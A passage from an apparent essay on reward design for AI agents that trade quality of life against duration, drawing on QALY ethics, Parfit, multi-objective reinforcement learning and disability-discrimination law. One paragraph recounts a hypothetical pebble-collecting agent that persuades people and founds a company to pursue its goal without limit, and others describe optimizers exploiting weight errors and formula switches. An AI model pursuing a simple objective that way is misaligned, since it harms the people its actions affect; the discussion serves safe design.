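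The steps also work on the QALY scale. If a life starts at 80 years with a quality of 0.95, and each step doubles its length and lowers its quality by 0.05, then after 17 steps it lasts about 10.5 million years at a quality of 0.10. Anyone who prefers the original 80 years has to reject at least one step or give up transitivity. A reader commenting under the post rejects a step, arguing that each one looks like an improvement only if everything else stays equal, and that the creature loses self-awareness somewhere between Haydn and the oyster.

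In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) leaves out the oyster and compares two futures for one person. The Century of Ecstasy is 100 years of extremely high quality. The Drab Eternity lasts forever and contains nothing bad, but its only good things are "muzak and potatoes". Parfit believes the century would be better for him than any amount of drab life. This puts him close to John Stuart Mill, who held that some pleasures are by their nature worth more than any amount of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, some people accept that the oyster's life becomes preferable if it is long enough, and critics of Mill ask how someone who values only pleasure could explain why higher pleasures are superior.

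Parfit raises the strongest objection to his own view. There is no obvious gap in quality between Mozart and muzak, even though they seem to belong to different categories. Haydn is not far below Mozart, other music is not far below Haydn, and so on down to muzak. It is hard to find a step at which no amount of the slightly worse music could make up for losing the slightly better music. Parfit admits that his view sometimes seems "crazy" to him. A builder who multiplies quality by duration has accepted, probably without considering it, that enough of the worse music makes up for the loss at every step.

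### A 1 percent chance of 6,000 years

The linear product leads to equally extreme choices about risk. It ranks a 1 percent chance of 6,000 good years, with immediate death otherwise, above 50 good years for certain, because the gamble averages 60 years. This follows from risk neutrality over duration, which makes every gamble exactly as good as living its average length for certain, however unlikely the long life is.

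The agent also has no reason to stop after one win. If it could then trade the 6,000 years for a 1 percent chance of 720,000, it would accept, because the average is 7,200. Together, the two gambles average 72 years and leave the patient dead in 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

A flatter curve for duration may only postpone the problem. With T^0.72, the gamble on 6,000 years loses to 50 years for certain, but a 1 percent chance of slightly more than 30,000 years wins. Any curve that rises without limit can justify such a gamble if the prize is long enough.

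Milder cases arise with realistic lifespans. Suppose an operation kills half of the patients and gives the others 21 more years, while patients who decline it live for 10. The operation scores higher on the linear product, by 10.5 to 10, but the median patient in Stiggelbout's testicular cancer study would refuse it.

### When the extremes matter

Chen and Marrero's blood-pressure agent can change how many years a patient lives, but it can't extend a life to 76,000 years. The oyster example is therefore irrelevant to it, and the ordinary disagreement between Plan A and Plan B matters far more. A program that only ranks three treatments supplied by a doctor is safer still, because it can't propose others.

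Software that controls people's time has more room to trade quality for duration. That room depends on the ratio between the longest and shortest durations the system can bring about. The 76,000-year life is 950 times as long as the 80-year one, and 16 waking hours are 960 times as long as one minute. An excellent one-minute answer with a quality of 0.95 therefore scores 0.95 quality-minutes, while 16 hours of nearly worthless scrolling with a quality of 0.001 scores 0.96. Agents that run without a fixed end, or that decide when an episode ends, have even more room.

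A builder can test whether the objective itself prevents absurd results by doubling the longest duration the system may consider and running the search again. If the best plan moves to the new limit, only the limit was preventing an absurd result.

The quality weights are also least reliable where the optimizer relies on them most. In a ten-year time trade-off, a weight of 0.001 would mean that ten years in a condition are worth less than four days of full health, a difference much too small for an interview to measure. If the true weight is −0.001 instead of 0.001, the 76,000 years are worth −76 years of full health. The same error hardly affects a ten-year plan, but it grows in proportion to duration. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who warns that people can easily mistake a slightly bad life for a slightly good one. He uses this to defend very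 long or numerous lives of low quality against our intuitions, but it is also a reason not to let a program pursue them.

Searching makes the errors worse because it favors conditions whose weights are overestimated. If 1,000 conditions are all exactly as bad as being dead, and their estimated weights have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.3. The optimizer will choose that condition and extend it as far as possible. Surveys about 10 or 30 years also don't show whether people could endure the same condition for 300. A sensible safeguard is to keep the search within the durations and conditions that the survey covered and to send anything outside that range to a person. Subtracting a margin for error from every weight is another option, but it can also reverse ordinary choices, such as the one between Plans A and B.

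### Letting duration level off

If L(T) has an upper limit, extra time can't make up for every loss of quality. For example, L(T) = 1 − e^(−T/50) starts at 0 and approaches 1. With this formula, 80 years at quality 0.95 score 0.76. A life at quality q always scores less than q, so no life with a quality below 0.76 can beat that score, however long it lasts. The formula also gives a reason to reject a particular step in the argument for the oyster. Going from 80 years at 0.95 to 160 years at 0.90 raises the score from 0.76 to 0.86, but going on to 320 years at 0.85 lowers it to 0.85.

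The drawback is that distant years hardly count. Even in perfect health, the years from 200 to 300 add less than 0.02, about as much as the first ten months of life. With a scale of 500 years instead of 50, they would add 0.12. But 80 years at 0.95 would then score only 0.14, and a life at 0.15 could beat that by lasting about 1,400 years. No choice of scale gives both strong protection against long, poor lives and much credit for long, good ones.

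This safeguard is also a form of standard discounting. Apart from a constant factor, 1 − e^(−T/50) is what a builder gets by discounting at 2 percent a year, or by using a yearly discount factor γ of about 0.98. It is therefore easy to implement as an ordinary reward. Engineers who use a discount factor may already have this protection, along with a neglect of the distant future that they may not have intended.

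This formula replaces extreme gambling with extreme caution. Someone with 200 years for certain already has 0.982 of the maximum, so an agent using the formula would keep them rather than take a 98 percent chance of a million equally good years. It is debatable whether that choice is absurd, but few people would consider the sacrifice small.

The curve also shrinks the weight of later suffering, so a century of misery that starts in year 200 would subtract almost nothing. The builder could apply the curve only to good time and count bad time in full, but this creates a different anomaly. If every year of a life had 364 perfect days and one day at −1, each further year after about 295 years would lower the total, because the perfect days would have lost nearly all their value and the bad day would still count in full.

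The power function offers less protection than it seems to. If the weights 0.95 and 0.001 come from time trade-offs, the earlier correction applies, and the builder must raise them to the same power as duration. The two lives then score 76^0.72 each and tie again. The exponential curve still offers protection after its own correction, because a condition worth 0.001 in a ten-year trade-off gets a weight of only about 0.0011.

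### Floors, thresholds and priority rules

Other safeguards restrict quality directly or give it priority. The table applies each rule to the same two lives and then shows how long a life at quality 0.8 would have to last to beat 80 years at 0.95.

| Rule | 80 years at 0.95 | 76,000 years at 0.001 | Years at 0.8 needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear product | 76 | 76 | More than 95 |
| T^0.72, weights unchanged | 22.3 | 3.3 | About 102 |
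| 1 − e^(−T/50) | 0.76 | 0.001 | About 148 |
| No credit after year 100 | 76 | 0.1 | More than 95 |
| No credit for years below 0.5 | 76 | 0 | More than 95 |
| Quality minus 0.5, times years | 36 | −37,924 | More than 120 |
| Higher quality first, then more years | Ranks higher | Ranks lower | No number is enough |

Stopping the count at year 100 defeats the long life, but it also gives the agent no reason to keep a healthy 100-year-old alive.

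A floor at 0.5 turns a small difference in quality into a large difference in score. Twenty years at 0.50 score 10 and twenty years at 0.49 score 0, so the agent would choose a week at 0.50 over twenty years at 0.49. It would also gain nothing by improving a patient's condition from 0.2 to 0.45. Since survey weights can easily be wrong by 0.1, the floor would exclude many patients by mistake.

Subtracting 0.5 from each weight avoids the jump, but it moves the zero point. Ten years at 0.4 then score −1, which is worse than the 0 for immediate death. A very long life just above the new zero can also still win, because slightly more than 36,000 years at 0.501 outscore the 80 good years.

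A builder might prefer to set a threshold for the average, for example by seeking the longest life with an average quality of at least 0.7. An optimizer would then add low-quality years if they extended the life and kept the average above the threshold. Starting from 80 years at 0.95, it could add 33 years at 0.1 and still have an average just over 0.7. There is also no way to tell during an episode whether the agent will meet the threshold, because later steps can lower the average. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley point out in a post on the Alignment Forum that a builder who wants a single reward must therefore keep separate totals outside the agent and withhold the reward until the end. Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent rewards are a partial remedy, provided that the agent can observe the totals.

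Priority rules come closest to Mill's and Parfit's view that some goods are superior to any amount of others. Parfit cites an extreme example from Cardinal Newman, who believed that one minor sin was worse than the most extreme agony of all mankind. The simplest priority rule, called lexicographic, compares quality first and uses duration only to break ties, so one day at quality 0.96 beats 80 years at 0.95. Putting duration first is no better, since 80 years and a day at 0.01 would beat 80 years at 0.95.

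Such rules work especially badly when outcomes are uncertain. If a superior good is worth more than any amount of ordinary comfort, even a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of getting it justifies giving up all comfort. This violates the continuity axiom. The weaker claim that only a large amount of the superior good beats any amount of the inferior one is more plausible, but Parfit's objection about gradual steps still applies to it.

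### A bonus for being alive

Some builders may want to protect life rather than quality, by adding a reward for survival itself, whatever the quality of the life. In *The Neutrality of Life*, Lee examines the corresponding philosophical view, that being alive is good in addition to the good things in a life. Applying his arguments to reward functions is an inference, but the mathematics is the same.

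If the bonus grows in proportion to time, an endless life with no pleasures, knowledge or friendships eventually outscores an excellent life of normal length. A one-off bonus that doesn't depend on length avoids this but fails for very short lives. Lee assumes a bonus large enough to make a mildly bad life of 73 years worth living. The same bonus would make a one-minute life worth living even if that minute contained all the badness of those 73 years, at more than 38 million times the intensity.

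Lee then tries a bonus that levels off, c × T/(T + n), the same curve that Broad proposed for value in general. If n is 73 years, a good 73-year life gets half of c for its length and almost half for its contents, so it scores slightly less than an empty eternity, which gets c. With the same n, a one-year life also counts as worth living when its average quality is nearly twice as bad as that of the worst acceptable 73-year life. Raising n makes the empty eternity more attractive, and lowering it makes brief, terrible lives more acceptable.

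Lee concludes that life itself is neutral, but this depends on his demand that the bonus outweigh what is bad in a bad life of normal length. As he acknowledges, a very small bonus produces much less shocking results, though it also achieves much less. A builder who adds a bonus should compare it with the worst condition the agent can prolong. If a year in that condition has a weight of −0.2 and the bonus is 0.3, the agent will try to prolong it.

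### One number or several

All of these rules, except strict priority on a continuous scale, produce a single number. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in "Reward is enough" (2021) that an agent could develop all the abilities associated with intelligence by maximizing a single reward. They argued that one reward can represent several goals as a weighted combination, and that a general method is preferable to special methods for multiple objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2021) that fixed weights cannot express some trade-offs.

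The running example can show why. Suppose that Plan C gives 15 years at quality 0.68, for 10.2 QALYs, which is more than Plan A's 9 or Plan B's 10. Now score each plan by a weighted sum instead, with a points for quality and b for each year:

- Plan A scores 0.9a + 10b.
- Plan B scores 0.5a + 20b.
- Plan C scores 0.68a + 15b.

The average of the scores for Plans A and B is 0.7a + 15b. For any positive a, this is higher than Plan C's score, so at least one of the other plans always beats Plan C. Plan C therefore cannot win under any weights, even though none of the three plans is worse than another on both quality and duration. Researchers call the set of such undominated options the Pareto front, and Plan C lies where the front bends inward.

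A coin toss between Plans A and B is worth only 9.5 QALYs on average, because each patient gets one plan or the other. A report that averages quality and duration separately would hide this. It would show 15 years and a quality of 0.7, which seem better than Plan C on both measures.

The example doesn't count against all single-number objectives, since Plan C easily has the highest QALY product. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with lexicographic rules, which no single number can represent when quality varies continuously. If one did, two years at any level of quality would have to score higher than one year at that level, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels couldn't overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other gap contained. That is impossible, because a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions.

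Rounding quality removes the difficulty. If quality comes in steps of 0.01 and no life reaches 1,000 years, then 100,000 × quality + years ranks every pair of lives by quality first and years second. This formula doesn't reproduce strict priority under risk, because it makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 0.01 in quality worth one year of life, though that is arguably an improvement.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that one signal can't combine drives with very different timescales. An animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days. Pitis's work-and-play example supports the narrower claim that the combination is possible if the weights depend on history.

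They propose giving the agent a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and a function that describes how the user values the combination. The agent learns how each action affects years and quality separately, and combines the two only when it has to choose. If a patient's priorities change, the agent can apply the new ones without relearning everything, whereas an agent trained only on the combined number has to start largely from scratch.

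The forum post adds a safety argument. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects and might learn to use tools, persuade people and even found a company to collect more. They present this as a strength, but Vamplew and colleagues see in it the familiar danger of pursuing a simple goal without limit. They report that in some of their experiments on side effects, a safe policy was much harder to find with a single reward than with several. They also acknowledge that multi-objective methods usually need more computation, and that researchers have spent much less time refining them.

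Separate rewards don't remove the exchange rate, though. An agent that keeps years and quality apart and then multiplies them will choose the 76,001-year life, just as the simpler agent would. But the separation lets the builder inspect and change the rule that combines them.

### Training for a range of trade-offs

Recent work on language models has moved towards offering several trade-offs instead of one. *SURF* (2026) notes that developers have to balance criteria such as helpfulness, faithfulness, harmlessness and style, and often need a family of systems for different preferences. The simplest way to produce such a family is to train repeatedly with different weights on the objectives.

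However, evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced results. Suppose that a treatment lasting T years, up to 20, has a quality of 1 − (T/20)², and that the builder maximizes a weighted sum of quality and T/20. Weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 on quality, with the remainder on duration, give treatments of 1.1, 4.3, 10 and 20 years, with none between 10 and 20. *SURF* steers the weights so that the solutions cover the Pareto front evenly.

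Other methods use gradients, which show how a small change to the model would affect each objective. They look for changes that improve all objectives at once, and typically stop at one solution where no small change can do so. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) and *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describe methods of this kind for training language models. Developers can also fine-tune one copy of a model for each objective and blend the copies' parameters in different proportions.

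*SURF* does not list duration among its criteria. Extending these methods to time and quality is an inference, but it would suit treatment planning, where a hospital could prepare plans for several exchange rates between them and show the patient what each leads to. Covering the front evenly would also include its extremes, so the builder would still need limits on duration.

### When neither life is better

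Someone may think that neither Haydn's life nor the oyster's is better, and that the two are not equally good either. This view rejects completeness, the first axiom behind every utility function in the earlier proofs. Improving one option slightly can distinguish this view from indifference. If the two lives were exactly equal, one more happy year would have to make Haydn's life better than the oyster's, so a person who still can't rank them after that change was not indifferent.

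The students in Stockholm and Rotterdam who marked a range of answers may have been in this position. A builder can represent such a range by using several formulas and ranking one plan above another only if all of them agree. With exponents from 0.72 to 1, for example, Plan A wins at one end of the range and Plan B at the other, so neither ranks above the other. Eighty years at 0.95 still ranks above Plan B, because it wins under every exponent in the range.

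Lee points out a problem with giving up comparison entirely. The reason for believing in the value of being alive was that it could make up for a lack of value in what a life contains, and it can't do that if the two values are incomparable. Partial comparison avoids this problem by leaving only the close cases open.

An agent still has to act in those cases, and a careless rule can cause harm. Suppose it switches a patient from Plan A to Plan B because neither is better. Later, for the same reason, it switches the patient from Plan B to a version of Plan A that gives them nine years instead of ten. Each switch is permissible, but the patient has lost a year for nothing. The agent can prevent this by remembering the plans it has given up and rejecting any new plan that is clearly worse than one of them. In medicine, an easier option is to show the patient both plans and ask which they prefer.

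## Adding up across people: disability, age and new users

Plans A and B are options for one patient, but a hospital's planning agent serves thousands of patients, and a video service has millions of viewers. The obvious way to extend the objective is to add everyone's totals. This works only if one unit represents the same amount of good for everyone, which no single person's choices can establish.

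### One unit for everyone

Broome finds this assumption "quite implausible". A quality of 0 means the same for everyone, because at that level life is no good at all to the person living it. But a quality of 1 means only that the person is healthy. One healthy person may have close friends and satisfying work while another has neither, yet a healthy year adds one QALY in both cases. If QALYs measured good accurately, prolonging a happy person's life would count for more than prolonging an unhappy person's.

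Broome calls this implication disturbing, and he sympathizes with the health economist George Torrance, who recommends QALYs because they count everyone's health equally. But Broome points out that the equal scale can also seem unfair, because restoring an old person to health produces fewer QALYs than restoring a young person, who has more time left. He would therefore measure benefit as accurately as possible and judge fairness separately. A hospital could then treat the patient who gains less for reasons of fairness, without overstating that patient's gain.

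Learned objectives have the same problem. Suppose an app must choose one layout for two users, Ana and Ben. The first layout is worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.4 to Ben, and the second is worth 0.5 to Ana and 0.6 to Ben, so the second has the higher total, 1.1 against 1.0. Tripling both of Ana's numbers would make the first layout win, 2.2 to 2.1, but she would still prefer the same layout, so we couldn't tell from her choices which set of numbers is right.

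If a developer fits the usual logistic model to each user separately, the model assigns larger differences in value to people who choose more consistently. A careful rater then has more influence on the sum than a distracted one who cares just as much. Rescaling everyone's ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 removes this advantage, but it gives someone who finds the app mildly pleasant the same range as someone who depends on it.

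### The disability objection

Suppose a treatment would give each of two people ten more years of life. One would live at quality 0.8 and the other at 0.6, because of a disability that the treatment doesn't affect. The treatment would therefore add 8 QALYs for the first person and 6 for the second. If a hospital can treat only one of them, an agent that maximizes QALYs will choose the first. If the hospital can treat both but pays at most £30,000 per QALY, it will spend up to £240,000 on the first person's treatment and only £180,000 on the second's.

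The philosopher John Harris made the best-known case against this in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). He accepts QALYs as a way to choose between treatments for one patient. Someone who would rather have one healthy year than three years of severe discomfort should get the treatment that gives them the healthy year. But this preference doesn't commit them to giving up their own three years so that a stranger can have a healthy one. Harris argues that a life has value mainly to the person living it, so people who equally want to go on living have equal claims.

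In Harris's example, six patients would each gain one year from treatment, and a seventh, George, would gain seven years from an operation that costs five times as much as each of theirs. George's operation produces more years for the money, because the same sum would buy only five years for the others. Harris objects that choosing George on this basis gives no value to the lives of those who die. He counts six people sacrificed for George, although at these prices the money would save only five. He would save as many lives as possible rather than as many years. Yet he admits that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having, so length matters to him at least when the gain is very short, and he doesn't say where it stops mattering.

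His most influential argument is about double jeopardy. An accident leaves someone with paraplegia, and the calculation then adds a second misfortune by giving that person lower priority for lifesaving treatment because of the paraplegia.

*Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance* (1996) defends QALYs against Harris with a test from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Suppose someone behind the veil has an equal chance of being either of the two patients above, and the hospital has one dose. If the hospital always treats the patient at 0.8, this person has a 50 percent chance of living and an expected total of 4 QALYs. If it tosses a coin, the chance of living is still 50 percent, but the expected total falls to 3.5.

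Harris answered that random selection makes everyone eligible to survive, while QALYs make only half the population eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues, in *Another peep behind the veil*, point out that a 100 percent chance of a 50 percent chance is still only a 50 percent chance. This answers Harris's point about odds, but the veil is still open to question. It treats a choice between two people as a gamble by one person, though someone disabled since birth never had a chance of being the person without the disability. Harris's first argument was that such a choice is different from a gamble.

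A separate reply, from *Disability, discrimination and death*, is that one can rank treatment that preserves the ability to walk above treatment that doesn't without believing that life in a wheelchair is worse than nothing. The paper also notes that people with disabilities often report being much happier than others expect. More accurate weights would therefore shrink the gap between 8 and 6, but some gap will remain as long as people prefer not to have a disability.

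*The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* (2025) treats the objection as a philosophical problem more than a practical one, because the evidence suggests that health agencies mostly don't use cost-effectiveness analysis in a discriminatory way. That evidence is less reassuring for an automated system, because an agency's committee can depart from the result, while an agent trained on the sum will apply it to every patient unless someone builds in an exception.

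### Weights below zero

*The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) makes a narrower objection to negative weights. Suppose a patient's condition has a weight of −0.1, and a new treatment would extend her life from 10 years to 20 at no extra cost. The treatment scores −1 QALY, so it counts as a loss even if she enjoys her life and wants more of it. The weight usually comes from members of the public who imagined the condition. When about 45,000 Swedes valued their own actual health, none of the resulting weights was below zero. The worst condition on the questionnaire had a weight of 0.34, whereas the British public's answers had put it at −0.594.

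An average can hide the effect. In Schneider's example, two patients have weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and ten more years of life cost £38,000 per patient. Their average weight is 0.3, so the treatment costs about £12,700 per QALY, under a limit of £20,000. Adding a third patient at −0.1 lowers the average to 0.167 and raises the cost to about £22,800 per QALY, so all three patients lose the treatment. If the third patient's weight were 0, the cost would be £19,000 per QALY and all three would get it.

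Schneider concedes that negative weights sometimes help people in the conditions that have them. By the British weights, restoring someone from the worst condition to full health for a year gains 1.59 QALYs, more than adding a year to a healthy person's life. But he argues that this advantage doesn't justify the disadvantage to others, and he concludes that economic evaluations shouldn't use negative weights. One alternative is to count added years with a negative weight as zero, but Schneider (2020) showed in an earlier draft that this has odd results. Ten more years at −0.1 and ten more at −0.5 both count as zero, and the slightest improvement during years the patient would have lived anyway outweighs any number of added years in such conditions.

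The best reply to Schneider is that some patients can't refuse treatment. His argument is about whether a health service should offer a treatment, which patients who find their lives unbearable can decline. He sets aside unconscious patients and young children, for whom he thinks others should decide as the patient would have. An agent that adjusts an unconscious patient's ventilator is making that kind of decision. If its objective never gives time a negative value, nothing in the objective will weigh against prolonging agony. A floor at zero therefore suits a system that offers options better than one that carries them out.

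### Repairs and what they cost

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) is an American non-profit that assesses whether drug prices are reasonable. Its *QALY and EVLY Guide* (2024) describes a second measure, the equal value life year (evLY), which gives every year a treatment adds the same weight, whoever receives it. Erik Nord and colleagues set this weight at 1 in the original 1999 proposal. ICER uses 0.851, the average quality weight of American adults, according to Healthcare Economist (2023). The two patients with ten extra years therefore gain 8.51 each, instead of 8 and 6.

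The fixed weight applies only to added time, and improvements during years the patient would have lived anyway keep their usual value. In an example from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, treatment extends a patient's time alive within one year from 0.7 to 0.9 of the year, at a quality of 0.7. Raising the weight on the extra time from 0.7 to 0.851 adds (0.851 − 0.7) × (0.9 − 0.7), or 0.0302. ICER (2025) uses the measure in its work on prices, reporting a new drug's potential effect on budgets at a price of $150,000 per evLY.

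A drawback of this repair is that it ignores the quality of the added years. If one drug gives a patient ten more years at 0.8 and another gives ten more years at 0.4 because of its side effects, both score 8.51. If the second drug gives eleven years, it scores higher, at 9.36, although almost any patient would choose the first.

The ranking can also depend on which treatment is already in use. Suppose Plan B gives only 14 years at 0.5, Plan A still gives 10 years at 0.9, and the current treatment gives one year at 0.5. Plan A gains 0.4 for the better first year and 9 × 0.851 for the added years, or 8.06 in total. Plan B gains 13 × 0.851, or 11.06, so it ranks higher. But if Plan A is already the standard treatment, switching to Plan B adds 4 × 0.851, or 3.40, and loses 0.4 in each of ten years, so Plan A ranks higher by 0.60. ISPOR's *Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total*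 describes a published example with the same kind of instability.

Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, found a stranger case. It uses an added-year weight of 1 and has two periods:

| | Chance of being alive in each period | Quality in each period | Score of the new therapy against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old standard | 90%, 59.5% | 0.10, 0.10 | −0.0043 |
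| Improved standard | 90%, 60.5% | 0.10, 0.10 | +0.0015 |
| New therapy | 80%, 70% | 0.05, 0.16 | |

The improved standard is better than the old one, since it has the same quality of life and a higher chance of survival. Yet the measure ranks the new therapy below the old standard and above the improved one, because the formula switches back to ordinary QALYs when a therapy doesn't extend total survival. The differences are tiny, but an optimizer that compares thousands of options could find and exploit such a switch.

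A related measure, health years in total, also counts each added year as 1 but includes changes in quality during that time. It therefore distinguishes the two drugs with different side effects, but Lakdawalla and Doctor show that it can reverse rankings too. *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences* defends the measure by arguing that real patients may not follow the rules of rational choice theory either. That is a fair point about describing patients, but it is less helpful to someone building an agent that could keep switching between the same options.

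Lakdawalla and Doctor prefer Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness (GRACE), which Lakdawalla helped to develop. GRACE replaces each quality weight Q with a utility W(Q) that has diminishing returns. If W is the square root, for example, going from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.19, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.11. It then divides everything by W(Q₀), where Q₀ is the person's quality of life before the illness. A year counts as

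W(Q)/W(Q₀).

If the two patients had their disabilities before they fell ill, Q equals Q₀ for both, so each added year counts as 1 and both gain 10. GRACE also avoids the reversals above because it uses the same divisor for all of one patient's options.

GRACE prevents discrimination by taking a person's health history into account. Using the square root again, each added year at a health level of 0.6 counts as only 0.77 for someone who was in full health before the illness, but as 1 for someone whose disability came before the illness. Lakdawalla and Doctor acknowledge that this works only under certain conditions, including a particular mathematical form for W.

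Severity weights instead multiply the QALYs of people who are very ill. In 2022 NICE adopted weights of 1.2 and 1.7 for patients who stand to lose a large amount or a large share of their remaining healthy life. These weights don't resolve the disability objection. If both of the patients above would die at once without treatment, both qualify for 1.7, and their totals rise from 8 and 6 to 13.6 and 10.2, leaving the ratio unchanged. The weights also jump at thresholds, so a patient just short of the threshold for 1.7 gets 1.2. And if the weight applies to patients who receive a new drug but not to those whose care the same money would have funded, two equally ill people can count differently.

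### Why no formula escapes

Beckstead and Ord show in *Bubbles under the wallpaper* that these difficulties aren't just flaws in particular formulas. In their example, Alice and Beth are both 20 and will soon die of a disease unless treated, but there are resources to treat only one of them. Alice would live for 45 more years but be blind. Beth could live for 60 more years and be blind, or for 35 in full health, and after careful thought she strongly prefers the 35 years.

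If both women would be blind, treating Beth seems right, because she would gain 60 years and Alice 45. If Beth would rather have 35 healthy years than 60 blind ones, overriding her preference would be pointless. But choosing Beth's 35 healthy years over Alice's 45 blind ones means giving up ten years of life because Alice would be blind, which looks like discrimination. Following all three judgments produces a cycle, in which each option is worse than another. Someone with these preferences would pay a penny for each switch to a better option and could end up back at the start with less money.

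Applying three of the measures to the example shows where each one fails. The calculations use a weight of 0.5 for blindness. The last row again uses the square root for W and assumes Alice was already blind before the illness.

| Measure | Alice, 45 years blind | Beth, 60 years blind | Beth, 35 healthy years | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 22.5 | 30 | 35 | Alice's blindness counts against her |
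| evLYs at 0.851 | 38.3 | 51.1 | 29.8 | Overrides Beth's preference |
| GRACE | 45 | 42.4 | 35 | Prefers Alice's 45 years to Beth's 60, and overrides Beth's preference |

A hospital could give the treatment to whoever would gain the most years from it, and let that person choose how to use it. Beckstead and Ord imagine a doctor who follows this rule and is about to give Beth the medicine for 35 healthy years when the vial for her 60-year option breaks. Nobody was going to use that vial, but Beth can no longer gain the most years, so the doctor must treat Alice instead. Lotteries lead to a similar contradiction, because the rules for setting each person's odds form the same cycle.

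Beckstead and Ord think the most tolerable choices are to accept either the disadvantage to disabled people or the cycle, though they don't claim to have proved that QALYs are right. Their result supports Broome's separation of benefit from fairness. A builder can't make every outcome look fair by adjusting the weights, but can report benefits separately and add explicit limits, such as a rule that disability may not lower anyone's priority for lifesaving treatment. Such a rule still has drawbacks, but the people who set it can see them.

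*Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* (2025) separates disadvantages that come from a shorter life from those that come from a lower quality of life. Equal value life years address only the second kind. If someone would gain 5 years from treatment instead of 10 because of a disability, their treatment still counts for half as much.

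### Age and the time horizon

Adding up years favors the young. Saving a 20-year-old who will live another 60 years at quality 0.8 gains 48 QALYs, while saving a 70-year-old who will live another 14 years at the same quality gains 11.2. Harris calls this ageist. The usual defense is that the 70-year-old has already had fifty years that the 20-year-old would miss. But the sum counts only future years, so at the same quality it would favor a 70-year-old with 14 years left over a 20-year-old with another illness who has 10.

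A short time horizon can have the opposite effect. In this invented example, two patients need the same organ:

| | 35-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years without a transplant | 3 | 1.5 |
| Years with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Lifetime gain | 27 | 10.5 |
| Gain within five years | 2 | 3.5 |

The younger patient gains far more over a lifetime, but the older one gains more within five years, because the younger patient would survive most of that time without a transplant. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, introduced a liver allocation score with this five-year horizon, the Transplant Benefit Score. It estimated how long each patient would survive over the next five years with the available liver and without it, then ranked patients by the difference. It did not weight survival by quality of life or count years beyond the fifth.

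A five-year limit is practical because predictions for five years are more reliable than predictions for thirty. Although the formula applies the same limit to everyone, it removes most of a young patient's benefit and little of a very old patient's. A builder can check this by recalculating the ranking with horizons of 5, 10 and 20 years and comparing the results by age. If the order changes a lot, the choice of horizon determines how much age matters, and someone should make that choice openly.

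### What the law restricts

American law limits the use of QALYs in several public programs. Oregon tried to use them to set healthcare priorities, but Beckstead and Ord report that the plan failed on anti-discrimination grounds. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. Lakdawalla and Doctor explain that the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, forbids using evidence in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending anyone else's.

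The 2022 wording rules out scoring ten extra years as 8 for one person and 6 for another. Because it concerns extending life, it appears to leave more room for quality weights when a treatment only relieves symptoms. Neither act stops a private organization such as ICER from publishing QALYs. A broader bill, H.R. 485, would have ended their use in all federal programs. A House subcommittee had approved it by July 2023, according to *QALYs: The Math Doesn't Work* (Sawhney, Dobes and O'Charoen, 2023), but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

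Two federal regulations from 2024 are more directly relevant to AI systems. One prohibits healthcare organizations that receive federal money from limiting access to treatment by using measures that place a lower value on extending someone's life because of a disability. The other prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes AI, and requires reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of such discrimination. Together they could apply to a hospital agent that maximizes QALYs, even if nobody intended it to treat disabled patients differently. Agencies can change regulations without a new act of Congress, so a builder needs to check the current text before relying on either one.

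The UK has no comparable ban. NICE generally counts a QALY the same whoever gains it, apart from adjustments such as the severity weights. Economists summarize this principle as "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY". The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect disabled people and different age groups. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which Turner and colleagues describe, could help with this by reporting who gains and who loses health alongside the total. An AI developer could report the same breakdown for users without changing the reward.

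### New users and new lives

A total can also rise because there are more people to count. Suppose one version of an app has 100 users who each spend 10 hours on it at quality 0.8, for a total of 800. Another version has 1,000 users who each spend 5 hours at quality 0.2, for a total of 1,000. The second version scores higher, although each user has a worse experience. In the extreme case, an enormous population with lives barely worth living outranks a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Harris raises a similar objection to QALYs. If life-years are what matter, he argues, the best health policy is to increase the population.

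Health economists avoid this by counting only people who already exist. Broome considers this intuitive, because someone who would otherwise never have existed doesn't seem to benefit from being created. But the value of saving a life then depends heavily on when a person begins to exist. Saving a premature baby counts for a whole lifetime of QALYs, while saving a fetus shortly before birth may count for nothing. He also shows that the principle behind this practice, which compares two actions only by their effects on people who will exist either way, can contradict itself.

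An app that counts only the people who would use both versions has the same problem. The table shows how much three people would gain from each version:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2 | 1 | Doesn't join |
| Version 2 | Doesn't join | 2 | 1 |
| Version 3 | 1 | Doesn't join | 2 |

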